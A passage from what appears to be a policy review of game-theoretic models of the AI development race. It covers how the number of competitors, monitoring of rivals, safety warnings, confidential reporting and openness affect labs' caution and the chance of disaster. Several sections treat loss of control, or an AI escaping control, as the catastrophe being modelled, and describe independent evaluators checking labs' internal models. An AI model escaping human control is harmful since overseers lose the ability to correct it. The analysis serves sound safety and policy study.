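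The same expression explains why two competitors can be the worst case in Polborn's model, which seems to contradict Gan's result. In Polborn's model, competitors gain strength by loosening the restrictions on their AI. Let v be the value of winning to the competitor that wants it most, divided by what it would lose in a disaster. If all competitors are equally careful, that competitor's incentive to loosen restrictions is proportional to (1 − 1/N) × v/(v + N). This is identical to Gan's (1 − 1/N)π if v stands for Π/B.

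This incentive is strongest with 1 + √(1 + v) competitors. An extra competitor adds a rival to overtake, but it also makes a small advantage less likely to decide who wins. If the prize is worth less than a disaster would cost (v below 1), two competitors have a stronger incentive than three or more. The incentive peaks at three competitors when v = 3, Gan's baseline, and at four when v = 8. Cutting the field from five to three could therefore make each remaining developer less careful under either model.

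The two models differ on whether an additional developer is dangerous in itself. Polborn assumes a single unknown threshold for the whole technology, beyond which any developer's system causes a disaster, so ten developers are no more dangerous than one if all are equally careful. Gan treats each lab as a separate source of danger. An outsider deciding whether to admit another developer would need to know whether advanced AI systems are likely to fail for a shared reason or for separate ones.

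### When competitors wait for each other

Shared risks can also make competitors hold back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that each choose between releasing an AI system now and testing it privately before deciding whether to release it. A release shows whether the system is safe more reliably than private tests do, and the firm can withdraw the system if it is unsafe. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the market. Because developers use similar methods, the firms' risks are correlated, so each can learn about its own system from what happens to its rival's.

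If the systems are probably safe, competing for market share can push both firms to release too early. Sometimes each does so only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues describe as fear of missing out. If the danger is greater, each firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from the result. One or both then wait, even though their combined profits would be higher if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, meaning that the two firms release early too little, not that the market has too few firms. If the danger is greater still, no firm releases early, with or without competition.

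A merged firm would avoid both mistakes because it would maximize the combined profits. It would still ignore harm it does not pay for and benefits it cannot charge for. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist's timing is right for society only if these two omissions balance, which requires the ratio of unpaid to paid harm to equal the ratio of consumers' gain to the firm's profit. For example, a firm liable for 20 out of every 100 in damage would release at the right time only if consumers gained four times its profit.

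The case for earlier release depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does more harm. Withdrawal is plausible for an unreliable or biased product, but much less so for an AI that has escaped control. When the possible harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that it is best if neither firm releases early, unless later profits and losses count for much more than present ones.

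### The case for more competitors

The legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, argues that a few protected companies will eventually serve the public badly. One example is Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph. Sending ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, while sending twenty cost 25 cents in England. The comparison shows that Western Union was expensive, but it is an odd argument for competition, because the British Post Office had run the inland telegraph as a public monopoly since 1870.

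Concentration could also do political harm, beyond its effect on prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a warning that a company with a decisive lead in AI could turn its economic dominance into political control. This is a serious objection to merging everyone into one project, but a crowded race may end the same way. Choi and colleagues note that a lab with better internal models can use them to build the next ones faster, which may put it too far ahead for rivals to catch up. If the contest is winner-takes-all, starting with many competitors does not prevent one from dominating. Who controls the winner and who can overrule it may matter more than how many competitors there were.

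Frazier also worries that safety rules protect established companies. Clinical trials and uncertain reviews make it very hard for new drug developers to compete, and regulators tend to treat new risks as worse than familiar ones. AI developers facing vague rules might likewise stick with established training methods even if new ones were safer.

Bueno de Mesquita gave UChicago Harris another reason companies might ask for regulation. A rule that binds everyone relieves each company of some of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company could have that motive and also want to shut out newcomers, so the content of a rule is better evidence of its purpose than a company's support for it. A limit on how fast the leading companies may advance is unlikely to be meant to protect them, whereas paperwork that only a large company can afford would protect them well. In the fixed-pool model,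 even that paperwork might reduce the danger by keeping the number of firms down.

The most direct argument for competition is that when two labs offer equally capable models, buyers will prefer the safer one. Frazier expects this, and suggests that companies may already be slower to adopt xAI's Grok than some versions of ChatGPT for this reason. Buyers need a real choice of models and good information for this to work, and Frazier points to disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 as a source of that information.

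*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* agrees that fierce competition should lead companies to spend heavily on preventing many kinds of accident, since a more reliable model is also a better product. But reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities suggest that they neglect the risk of rare catastrophes. Customers can see whether a model makes mistakes at work, but they have little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a disaster that would mostly hit other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites recommendation algorithms as a precedent, arguing that a competitive market did not stop addictive ones from spreading.

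Frazier concedes that more labs at the frontier may make loss of control or the theft of a model's weights more likely, but accepts that risk on the grounds that the harm from concentration is certain. That is hard to defend if the uncertain harm is permanent, because concentration can be temporary. By Frazier's own account, a new communications technology eventually gave Americans an alternative to Western Union.

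### Merger law and today's market

Competition authorities normally try to keep markets open to new firms, whereas the fixed-pool model supports having fewer firms. Choi and colleagues looked at several authorities' reports on the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build other products on. None of the reports systematically examined how competition affects safety. Choi and colleagues suggest that the authorities may see safety as outside their field, or may want to lower barriers to entry so that their own countries can keep up internationally.

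Developers can cooperate without merging. Gan notes that under American law the Justice Department weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against their harm to competition, instead of banning them outright. Gan's model supports treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but it contains no prices, so it cannot show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A merger or joint venture between American labs would also leave Chinese developers in the race.

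The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when it scores above 1,800, equivalent to between five and six equal firms. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the use of frontier models at about 1,150, equivalent to almost nine equal firms, and cloud computing at 1,410.

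The result depends on how one defines the market. In January 2026 Frazier put OpenAI's share of the consumer market for AI services at about 60 percent, which alone contributes 3,600 points, twice the threshold. But usage doesn't show which company could reach AGI first, because a company can serve many customers with a model that is months behind. Gul describes the frontier as largely Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If that is right and the three are roughly equal, the index for the race is about 3,300.

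Concentration is much higher among the suppliers. One company does nearly 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins the parts of current AI chips, and another makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Three firms supply almost all the high-bandwidth memory, which has a concentration score of 4,174. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot address most of these bottlenecks because they are in other countries or under state control, so governments fight over them with export controls and industrial policy. Access to packaging or memory may therefore affect who can enter the race more than any merger ruling does.

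### Entering the race to make it safer

Some competitors joined the race partly because their founders worried about it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg had already written about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2015 Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. They and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that year. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, largely because they wanted a company more focused on safety.

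OpenAI and Anthropic thus both grew out of distrust of an earlier developer. The campaign group ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* argues that fear of the wrong people building AGI leads such founders to cut corners themselves. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this fear corresponds to enmity, which makes teams less safe. The founders answer that powerful AI will come with or without them, so it is better to have careful people among the leaders.

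That answer depends on the newcomer staying careful. In Polborn's model it would not, because all the competitors end up equally careless. The fixed-pool model gives a more hopeful result. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm convincingly commits to safer and slower development, its competitors should slow down as well.

OpenAI made a commitment of this kind in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge to decide whether a rival qualified.

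The promise has not taken OpenAI out of the race. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival in September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra as a "generational leap" toward it. People inside OpenAI also debated how far and how fast the race could safely go. A company that believes it is about to build AGI has little reason to think someone else will build it first.

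Keeping the promise could make a large difference. In Gan's three-lab model, if one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce the share of their computing power they use for it from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of disaster falls from 75 to 57 percent. This scenario leaves out the second half of the promise, assisting a rival, which would give the rival more chips and researchers that it could use for safety or speed.

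A public developer might keep to a slow pace more easily than a company, because it would not have to satisfy investors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments, even though it adds a competitor. UChicago Harris says the project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. It adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

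Private labs may not always respond that way. In Gan's model, if one of N equal labs slows slightly, the others slow too only if the ratio of the prize (Π) to the value of each lab's business (B) is greater than N(N − 2). This is always true with two labs, but with three the prize must be worth more than three times each lab's business, and with four more than eight times. Below that level the other labs speed up, because the slower lab has improved their chances, which makes extending their lead more valuable. A cautious public entrant is therefore more likely to slow a race between a few labs than one between many.

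Frazier wants more public computing centres like California's CalCompute and New York's Empire AI, which would give researchers and start-ups affordable access to chips. These centres would help safety researchers who cannot afford their own chips, but if they also helped start-ups reach the frontier, they would add private competitors with no commitment to go slowly.

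## Letting competitors see one another's progress

Developers rarely know exactly where their rivals stand. Outsiders can change that by testing models, requiring companies to disclose what they are doing, or reporting on them in the press. A competitor may learn how capable a rival is, whether it has slowed down, or what dangers it has found, and the effect on the race depends on which. For example, evidence that a rival has slowed down can ease the race, while a warning about danger can speed it up because it suggests how far the rival has got.

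### How capable a rival is

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safest when developers don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. In practice, outsiders can hardly keep a developer from knowing its own capabilities, so they can influence only whether it also knows its rivals'. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race between two states is usually safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own.

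They keep most of the 2013 rules but add luck, so the competitor with the higher score doesn't always win. The leader's odds of winning are exp(md) to 1, where exp is the exponential function, d is the lead in score and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 65 percent of the time at m = 6 and 99 percent of the time at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 percent, which matches the 2013 rule.

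Luck has its largest effect on two states that know they are equally capable. If both choose safety level s and one then cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth e × s more than losing, where e is enmity, so the expected gain is ε × mes/4. The expected loss is ε/2, because the state wins half the time and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Setting the two equal gives s = 2/(me), or complete safety if that is above 1. With e = 0.9, the states would take no precautions under the 2013 rule, but here they choose a safety level of 0.11 at m = 20 and 0.37 at m = 6, and they take full precautions once m falls to about 2.2.

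A state that cannot see its rival's progress responds more slowly to luck. It never learns that one side is too far ahead to catch, so it keeps cutting safety in case the race is close, even when doing so gains it little. In an example with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

The exception is therefore limited to decisive races between hostile rivals in which capability matters enough. When luck plays no part, the 2013 formulas put the chance of disaster in this example at about 49 percent with either kind of knowledge. Public knowledge does clear harm only when µ is larger, as in the earlier example with e = 0.5 and µ = 4, where it raised the chance of disaster from 4.7 percent to 12 percent.

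A decisiveness of 6, at which a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time, is not extreme, and real races could be more or less decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. Developers who mostly improve a known kind of model by adding computing power may be in a fairly decisive race.

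Decisiveness can also rise as a race nears its end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work accurately, and it spent heavily. By 1944 the Manhattan Project's total cost had reached 0.4 percent of the country's GDP. If AI follows the same course, publishing each developer's capabilities could calm the race in its early years and intensify it near the end.

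Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of information with four historical cases.

| | Narrow gap with the leader | Wide gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability hidden** | Lower risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| **Capability public** | Higher risk: the space race | Lower risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", but gave no proof. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. It discovered the mistake in 1961, when it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Albert Einstein described a similar error about Germany. He said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb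 if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. He reversed that decision, and the first American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. Argentina and Brazil could build such weapons but choose not to, knowing how far ahead the nuclear powers are.

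This is weak evidence, because there is only one case for each combination and some of the cases have other explanations. For example, states that accept the non-proliferation treaty receive peaceful nuclear technology in return and would risk retaliation if they raced. Khrushchev's boast shows the harm of a false claim as much as the harm of secrecy, since an independent test would have exposed it.

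AI developers sometimes reveal their progress voluntarily. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that in April 2026 Anthropic published a summary of benchmark results for a model it had not released. In the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a rival that learned from such news that it was far behind would compete less, while one that learned it was close would cut safety.

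Rumours can also prompt competitors to respond. According to Ding, OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Capabilities are thus hard to keep secret, and leaks may be less accurate than a published test.

### Whether a rival has slowed down

Amodei and Hassabis say they would prefer to pause if their competitors did. A developer in that position needs some way to tell whether the others have stopped. In July 2026 Fudenberg and Koh modeled this problem with two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and each keeps earning from the technology it already has.

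If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a ceiling. Suppose one firm has stopped and its rival is level with it. Continuing alone would raise the rival's profits but also risk disaster. The ceiling is the first point at which that risk matches the proportional gain in profit. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will see it stop and want to stop too, so neither goes further.

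Competition can still push the technology further than a monopolist would. In one example, two firms compete for market share, and a small advantage in technology wins a larger share. A monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while two rivals could continue for up to about 3.5. In another example, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and the figures are much closer, at 0.51 for a monopolist and 0.59 for two rivals.

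#### Slow news

The longer a rival takes to notice that a firm has stopped, the more ground that firm loses. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, described here with one unit of time as a year. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent. The firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and disaster would arrive after one year on average. If both firms stop immediately, each firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profits. That falls to 1.18 times if both race until disaster, and to 0.74 times for a firm that stops while its rival never does.

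Racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the average delay is so long that stopping first is worth less than 1.18. Each firm then races because the other does, though both would be far better off if they stopped together. In this example, the average delay has to exceed 15 years, so slow news alone would seldom cause endless racing when disaster is a year away on average. The required delay is shorter when the danger is smaller.

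Even with faster news, both firms may continue past the ceiling for a while, as in a war of attrition, because each would rather stop second. But a firm that outlasts its rival gains only the extra profit it earns before the news arrives, so firms hold out for less time when news is faster. As the delay approaches zero, so does their expected overshoot.

#### Trust

The firms may also doubt each other's intentions. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that each rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. They call this type irrational, but a company whose leaders dismissed the danger would behave the same way.

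If two firms are willing to stop, they can both stop at an agreed time without waiting for confirmation, or one can stop first and hope the other sees it and follows. Each approach requires a minimum level of trust, meaning the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example above.

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Trust needed to stop at an agreed time | Trust needed to stop first |
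|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 3 months | 29% | 6% |

With a four-year delay and trust below 7 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Between 7 and 30 percent, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Above 30 percent, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival is likely enough to keep racing, which makes endless racing less likely. If trust is 50 percent, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 19 percent.

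The table also shows why faster monitoring can do harm before it helps. If trust is 8.3 percent and the delay is four years, the firms can stop at an agreed time, because a firm that waited for confirmation would be exposed to danger for too long. With a one-year delay, the danger from waiting is small enough that each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement collapses. News still travels too slowly for either firm to risk stopping first. With a three-month delay, stopping first becomes worthwhile. At this level of trust, every equilibrium is a race to disaster when the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years.

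An outsider who improves monitoring gradually could therefore make matters worse before they get better. Building trust would avoid this problem, and monitoring cannot fully replace trust. Even when news arrives instantly, the firms in this example never stop if trust is below about 5 percent.

These thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth much more than a race that will probably end within a few years. Firms that see less danger need much more trust. With a four-year delay, lowering the rate of disaster from 1 to 0.6 a year raises the thresholds from 7 and 30 percent to 34 and 63 percent.

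The ceiling also depends on firms being unable to resume once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if a firm can resume, rivals might use the threat of resuming to prolong the race or to hold each other to an earlier stop. A real pause would be easy to reverse, so monitors would have to keep watching after it began.

#### Hidden models

In September 2026 Fudenberg and Koh published a second model, in which two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster is possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. In a pacing equilibrium, both firms advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge. If either goes faster, the other starts racing as soon as it finds out.

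Rivals can see released models, but not always the more capable ones that companies use internally. If every model stays hidden for a fixed time before release, a firm can race at full speed for that long before its rival responds. Suppose that time is a year, and the rival meanwhile advances only as fast as safety knowledge, at half of full speed. The firm then gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress. Its rival can match its speed from then on but cannot undo the lead.

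The length of lag at which pacing breaks down depends on the danger. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a firm's profits rise at 50 percent a year from its own full-speed progress and fall at 45 percent a year from its rival's. Future profits are discounted at 10 percent a year, safety knowledge again advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The formulas then give the following limits.

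| Yearly rate of disaster when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | None |
| 3% | 3.5 months |
| 5% | 16 months |
| 10% | 46 months |
| 25% or more | Any |

Shortening the lag helps most in the middle of this range, because a firm would break away at lower danger even if its rival could see it immediately, and at high enough danger it keeps to the safe pace without the threat of retaliation. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so a shorter lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

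Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside a company could shorten the lag, and name METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, as an example. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and, as the news agency AP (2026) reported, found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

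METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones rested on evidence that readers could not see. Competitors learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving, but not how it had achieved that speed. An agreement on pacing would need a similar division, because each developer has to know that the others are keeping to the agreed speed but does not need to know their methods. The drawback is that everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement of the hidden evidence.

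An evaluator with access to that evidence can also challenge what a company says about itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival could not have discovered that disagreement from the released models alone.

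Better monitoring may show that a company has sped up, as METR reported of Anthropic. In the September model, a firm that discovers its rival has abandoned a safe pace responds by racing. An evaluator can support restraint only if the companies are holding back. Regular assessments are more useful for this than a single one, because a company could change speed soon after the evaluator left.

### What dangers a rival has found

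On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. Competitors also learned from the warning that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. According to Ding, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity that it had run since February.

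Ding cautions that public records cannot show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Expanding access for defenders is also different from speeding up research. Anthropic published benchmark results with the warning, so competitors did not have to infer the model's abilities from the warning alone.

Ding isolates that inference by modeling a lab that can publish proof of a danger but no measure of its own progress. Defenders who see the warning take steps that make an accident less likely. A rival who sees it can either keep to its schedule or bring forward its next research investment, which Ding calls pursuit. Proof of the danger makes pursuit less attractive. But labs that find dangers tend to be more advanced, so the warning is also a sign that the rival may be falling behind.

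#### Who chooses to warn

Suppose that 60 percent of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced (q = 0.6), and that a rival gains from pursuit if it thinks the lab has more than a 40 percent chance of being advanced (u = 0.4). Pursuit reduces an advanced lab's payoff by 2 and a less advanced lab's by 1, because the advanced lab has a more valuable lead to lose. A lab's gain from reporting, b, includes the benefit of the defenders' work and any outside reward. Preparing a report reduces the lab's payoff by a random amount between 0 and C, with C = 5.

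Let x be the share of warnings that lead to pursuit. An advanced lab issues a warning if its cost is below b − 2x, and a less advanced lab if its cost is below b − x. They therefore report (b − 2x)/5 and (b − x)/5 of their findings. Since 60 percent of findings come from advanced labs, the chance that a warning comes from one is

0.6(b − 2x) / [0.6(b − 2x) + 0.4(b − x)].

Suppose the return is 1.4. If the rival never pursued after a warning, both kinds of lab would report equally often, 60 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs, and pursuit would be worthwhile. If the rival always pursued, no advanced lab would report, since it would lose 2 to gain at most 1.4. All warnings would then come from less advanced labs, and pursuit would not be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival pursues just often enough to lower the chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab to 40 percent,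 where it is indifferent between pursuing and not pursuing. Setting the expression above to 0.4 gives x = b/2.8, so the rival pursues after 50 percent of warnings.

If a government or funder rewards reporting and the return rises from 1.4 to 2.1, the number of warnings rises by half, but pursuit now follows 75 percent of them. The last column of the table adds a confidential channel, explained below.

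| | Return of 1.4 | Return of 2.1 | Return of 1.4, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs' findings that lead to a public warning | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Less advanced labs' findings that lead to a public warning | 18% | 27% | 26% |
| Public warnings per 100 findings | 12 | 18 | 17 |
| Confidential reports per 100 findings | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced lab | 40% | 40% | 40% |
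| Public warnings that lead to pursuit | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Cases of pursuit per 100 findings | 6 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The reward more than doubles how often the rival speeds up, yet the rival still believes there is a 40 percent chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab. If the rival's behavior didn't change, the reward would persuade more of the advanced labs to report and so raise that belief. But the rival speeds up more often, which discourages just enough advanced labs from reporting to bring the belief back to 40 percent. Someone who checked only the number and technical content of the warnings would not notice that the rival was speeding up more often. The belief stays exactly constant because the model has a single threshold for speeding up. If rivals differ in how burdensome speeding up is for them, Ding finds that the belief rises somewhat.

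#### Whether warnings reduce danger

More warnings also bring more protection, so their effect on safety depends on how much protection each one provides. Suppose defenders lower the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points after each warning, and pursuit raises it by 5 points when it follows. If pursuit follows half of all warnings, it adds an average of 2.5 points per warning, so each warning lowers the risk by 0.5 points on average. If pursuit follows three-quarters of them, it adds 3.75 points, and each warning raises the risk by 0.75 points. In this example, warnings raise the average risk once the return exceeds 1.68.

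Ding shows that warnings always reduce the risk if labs get no outside reward for issuing them. A lab suffers in an accident too, so it would not accept the drawbacks of reporting and pursuit unless the warning's protection outweighed the danger that pursuit adds. This assumes that the lab bears the full danger of pursuit, which it may not if most of the harm would fall on people outside the industry. The lab also ignores benefits to others, so it may issue too few warnings. In some conditions, a limited reward makes an accident less likely, but a larger one makes it more likely.

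A law requiring labs to publish every dangerous finding would stop advanced labs from staying silent. But with the numbers above, 60 percent of findings would then come from advanced labs, and the rival would respond to all of them. Each publication would add 5 points of risk and remove 3, for a net increase of 2.

#### Reporting in confidence

In Ding's model, a lab can warn defenders publicly or through a confidential channel that doesn't alert its rival. Suppose a public warning returns 1.4 and a confidential report, which reaches fewer defenders, returns 1.2. An advanced lab that reports confidentially gives up 0.2 but avoids the risk of losing 2 to pursuit. It is indifferent between the channels when pursuit follows 10 percent of public warnings. If pursuit were more common, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to respond to public warnings.

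Less advanced labs still issue public warnings because they have less to lose. Labs report about 25 of every 100 findings, compared with 12 when they can only warn publicly. Pursuit per public warning falls from 50 to 10 percent, while the rival's belief about public warnings again stays at 40 percent. Rewarding both channels equally would no longer increase pursuit per warning, since their returns would still differ by 0.2.

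In April 2026, Anthropic combined the two approaches by announcing the model's danger publicly and passing details of unpatched vulnerabilities to the affected parties through coordinated disclosure. This kept the details from attackers, but the public announcement still let competitors learn about the model.

The benefits of a confidential channel depend on whether it stays confidential and reaches enough defenders. Such a channel also makes it harder for the public to know what labs have found. Ding suggests that an oversight body or independent evaluator could hold confidential records of mandatory tests and compare them with the public warnings to see how often advanced labs keep dangerous findings to themselves.

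## Sharing the technology and the safety research

A developer that knows the size of its rival's lead must still do its own research to catch up, but it can skip some of that work if the rival shares its technology. Developers share in four main ways. They publish capability methods, such as algorithms and training code. They release open weights, which let anyone run and adapt a finished model but do not show how to train a better one. They publish safety methods, such as tests for dangerous behavior. They also exchange information privately, usually about threats and flaws. Outsiders have some influence over all four. For example, funders can require the researchers they pay to publish, and governments can subsidize or restrict open models.

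### How openness narrows the lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world gains when developers publish their code, algorithms and scientific insights as soon as they can. In the short run it probably does, because software costs almost nothing to copy and more people can use it. The medium-term effect on the speed of research is less clear. Requiring every developer to publish would reduce duplicated work, but also the monopoly profits that pay for research. A single lab that chooses to publish its work probably speeds progress.

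Bostrom worries more about the long run, when someone is close to building superhuman AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can get close to the best AI and the leader's lead shrinks. Suppose a system needs six months of work on its controls after everything else is finished. A leader that is four months ahead cannot do that work, or add a safety measure that makes its AI much slower, without being overtaken. The more competitors are close behind, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

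Openness can also weaken the motive to race, because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues allows a rough comparison of this effect with that of narrowing the leads. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, and with differences in capability (µ) and enmity (e) both set to 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent. If shared code halves µ, the chance rises to 83 percent. If sharing also halves e, the chance falls back to 67 percent. In this range, openness makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the differences in capability.

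A smaller lead can sometimes reduce the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up adds danger. But if the rivals are very hostile and already close, the shared risk can fall when the laggard catches up.

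Bostrom considers a compromise in which developers start open and close later. Whatever they publish early would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But a developer that can stop sharing at any time has not made a credible promise to share the final prize, so the compromise loses much of openness's calming effect on the race. Developers have moved in this direction. In 2017 researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest work. In 2026 Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because that evidence could have helped other developers go faster.

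Bostrom favors sharing safety methods as long as it does not reveal too much else. Outside researchers may be especially useful in safety work, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do. The condition matters because some methods improve both safety and capability. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as alignment research and also made chatbots much more useful. Labs may also use better safety methods as a reason to go faster.

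### When no lab can keep a finding to itself

Gan finds that openness could slow a race almost to a halt if it is complete. If every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier, and research at any lab brings the final milestone closer for all of them equally. A lab then cannot improve its odds of winning the prize by working faster, and each of N labs wins with probability 1/N.

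Publication also makes each lab in a three-lab race take account of all the danger its research adds, instead of the third it would count if the research were private. A lab can then arrive a month earlier only if the other two do too, which adds danger from all three.

To see why this leads to the jointly best pace, let z be the labs' average research share, H(z) the cumulative hazard and T(z) the arrival date. As before, r is the discount rate, Π is the prize and B is the value of each lab's business. Each lab's payoff is then

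exp(−H(z)) × exp(−rT(z)) × (Π/N + B).

The last factor does not depend on anyone's speed. Each lab therefore wants the z that maximizes the first two factors, and the labs would choose the same z if they set a common rule together. The table compares this with two races in which labs keep their findings private.

| | Hurdle for a month's delay (%) | Computing power for research (%) | Length of the race (months) | Chance of disaster (%) |
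|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, speed helps to win | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Private findings, prize awarded by lot | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Complete and immediate publication | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the contest. Publication lowers the research share further, from 0.33 to 0.06 percent, because it also removes the hazard externality. The 0.06 percent is an average across the three labs, so one lab could do all the research at 0.18 percent while the other two did none.

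This is consistent with Bostrom. Partial openness keeps competitors close together, and any of them can still get ahead by hurrying. In Gan's ideal case, hurrying gives no advantage because rivals get the results at the same time. This benefit depends on there being no exceptions, but Gan names three exceptions.

One problem with requiring labs to publish is delay, because a lab that publishes six months late can be six months ahead until then. With Gan's values, a six-month lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 44 percent, and a one-year lead raises it to 55 percent. Labs can also keep their best research private, which again gives them an incentive to move fast. A publication rule would therefore need inspectors who could tell what a lab had left out.

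The third problem is foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. If American labs published everything and Chinese labs did not, the Chinese labs would have all the American findings as well as their own. Sharing findings only with domestic labs would avoid this only if nothing leaked. The model also covers only the danger that developers lose control of their AI, not the danger that criminals or hostile states use what the labs publish.

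### Trading technology for restraint

A leader can also share technology with a rival on condition that the rival leaves the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing toward a breakthrough called transformative AI. Neither knows how many more discoveries the breakthrough requires. In each period, a state that does research may make a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

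The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure of reaching the breakthrough first. Accidents become rarer because only one state tries out new technology. But in the paper's main example, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

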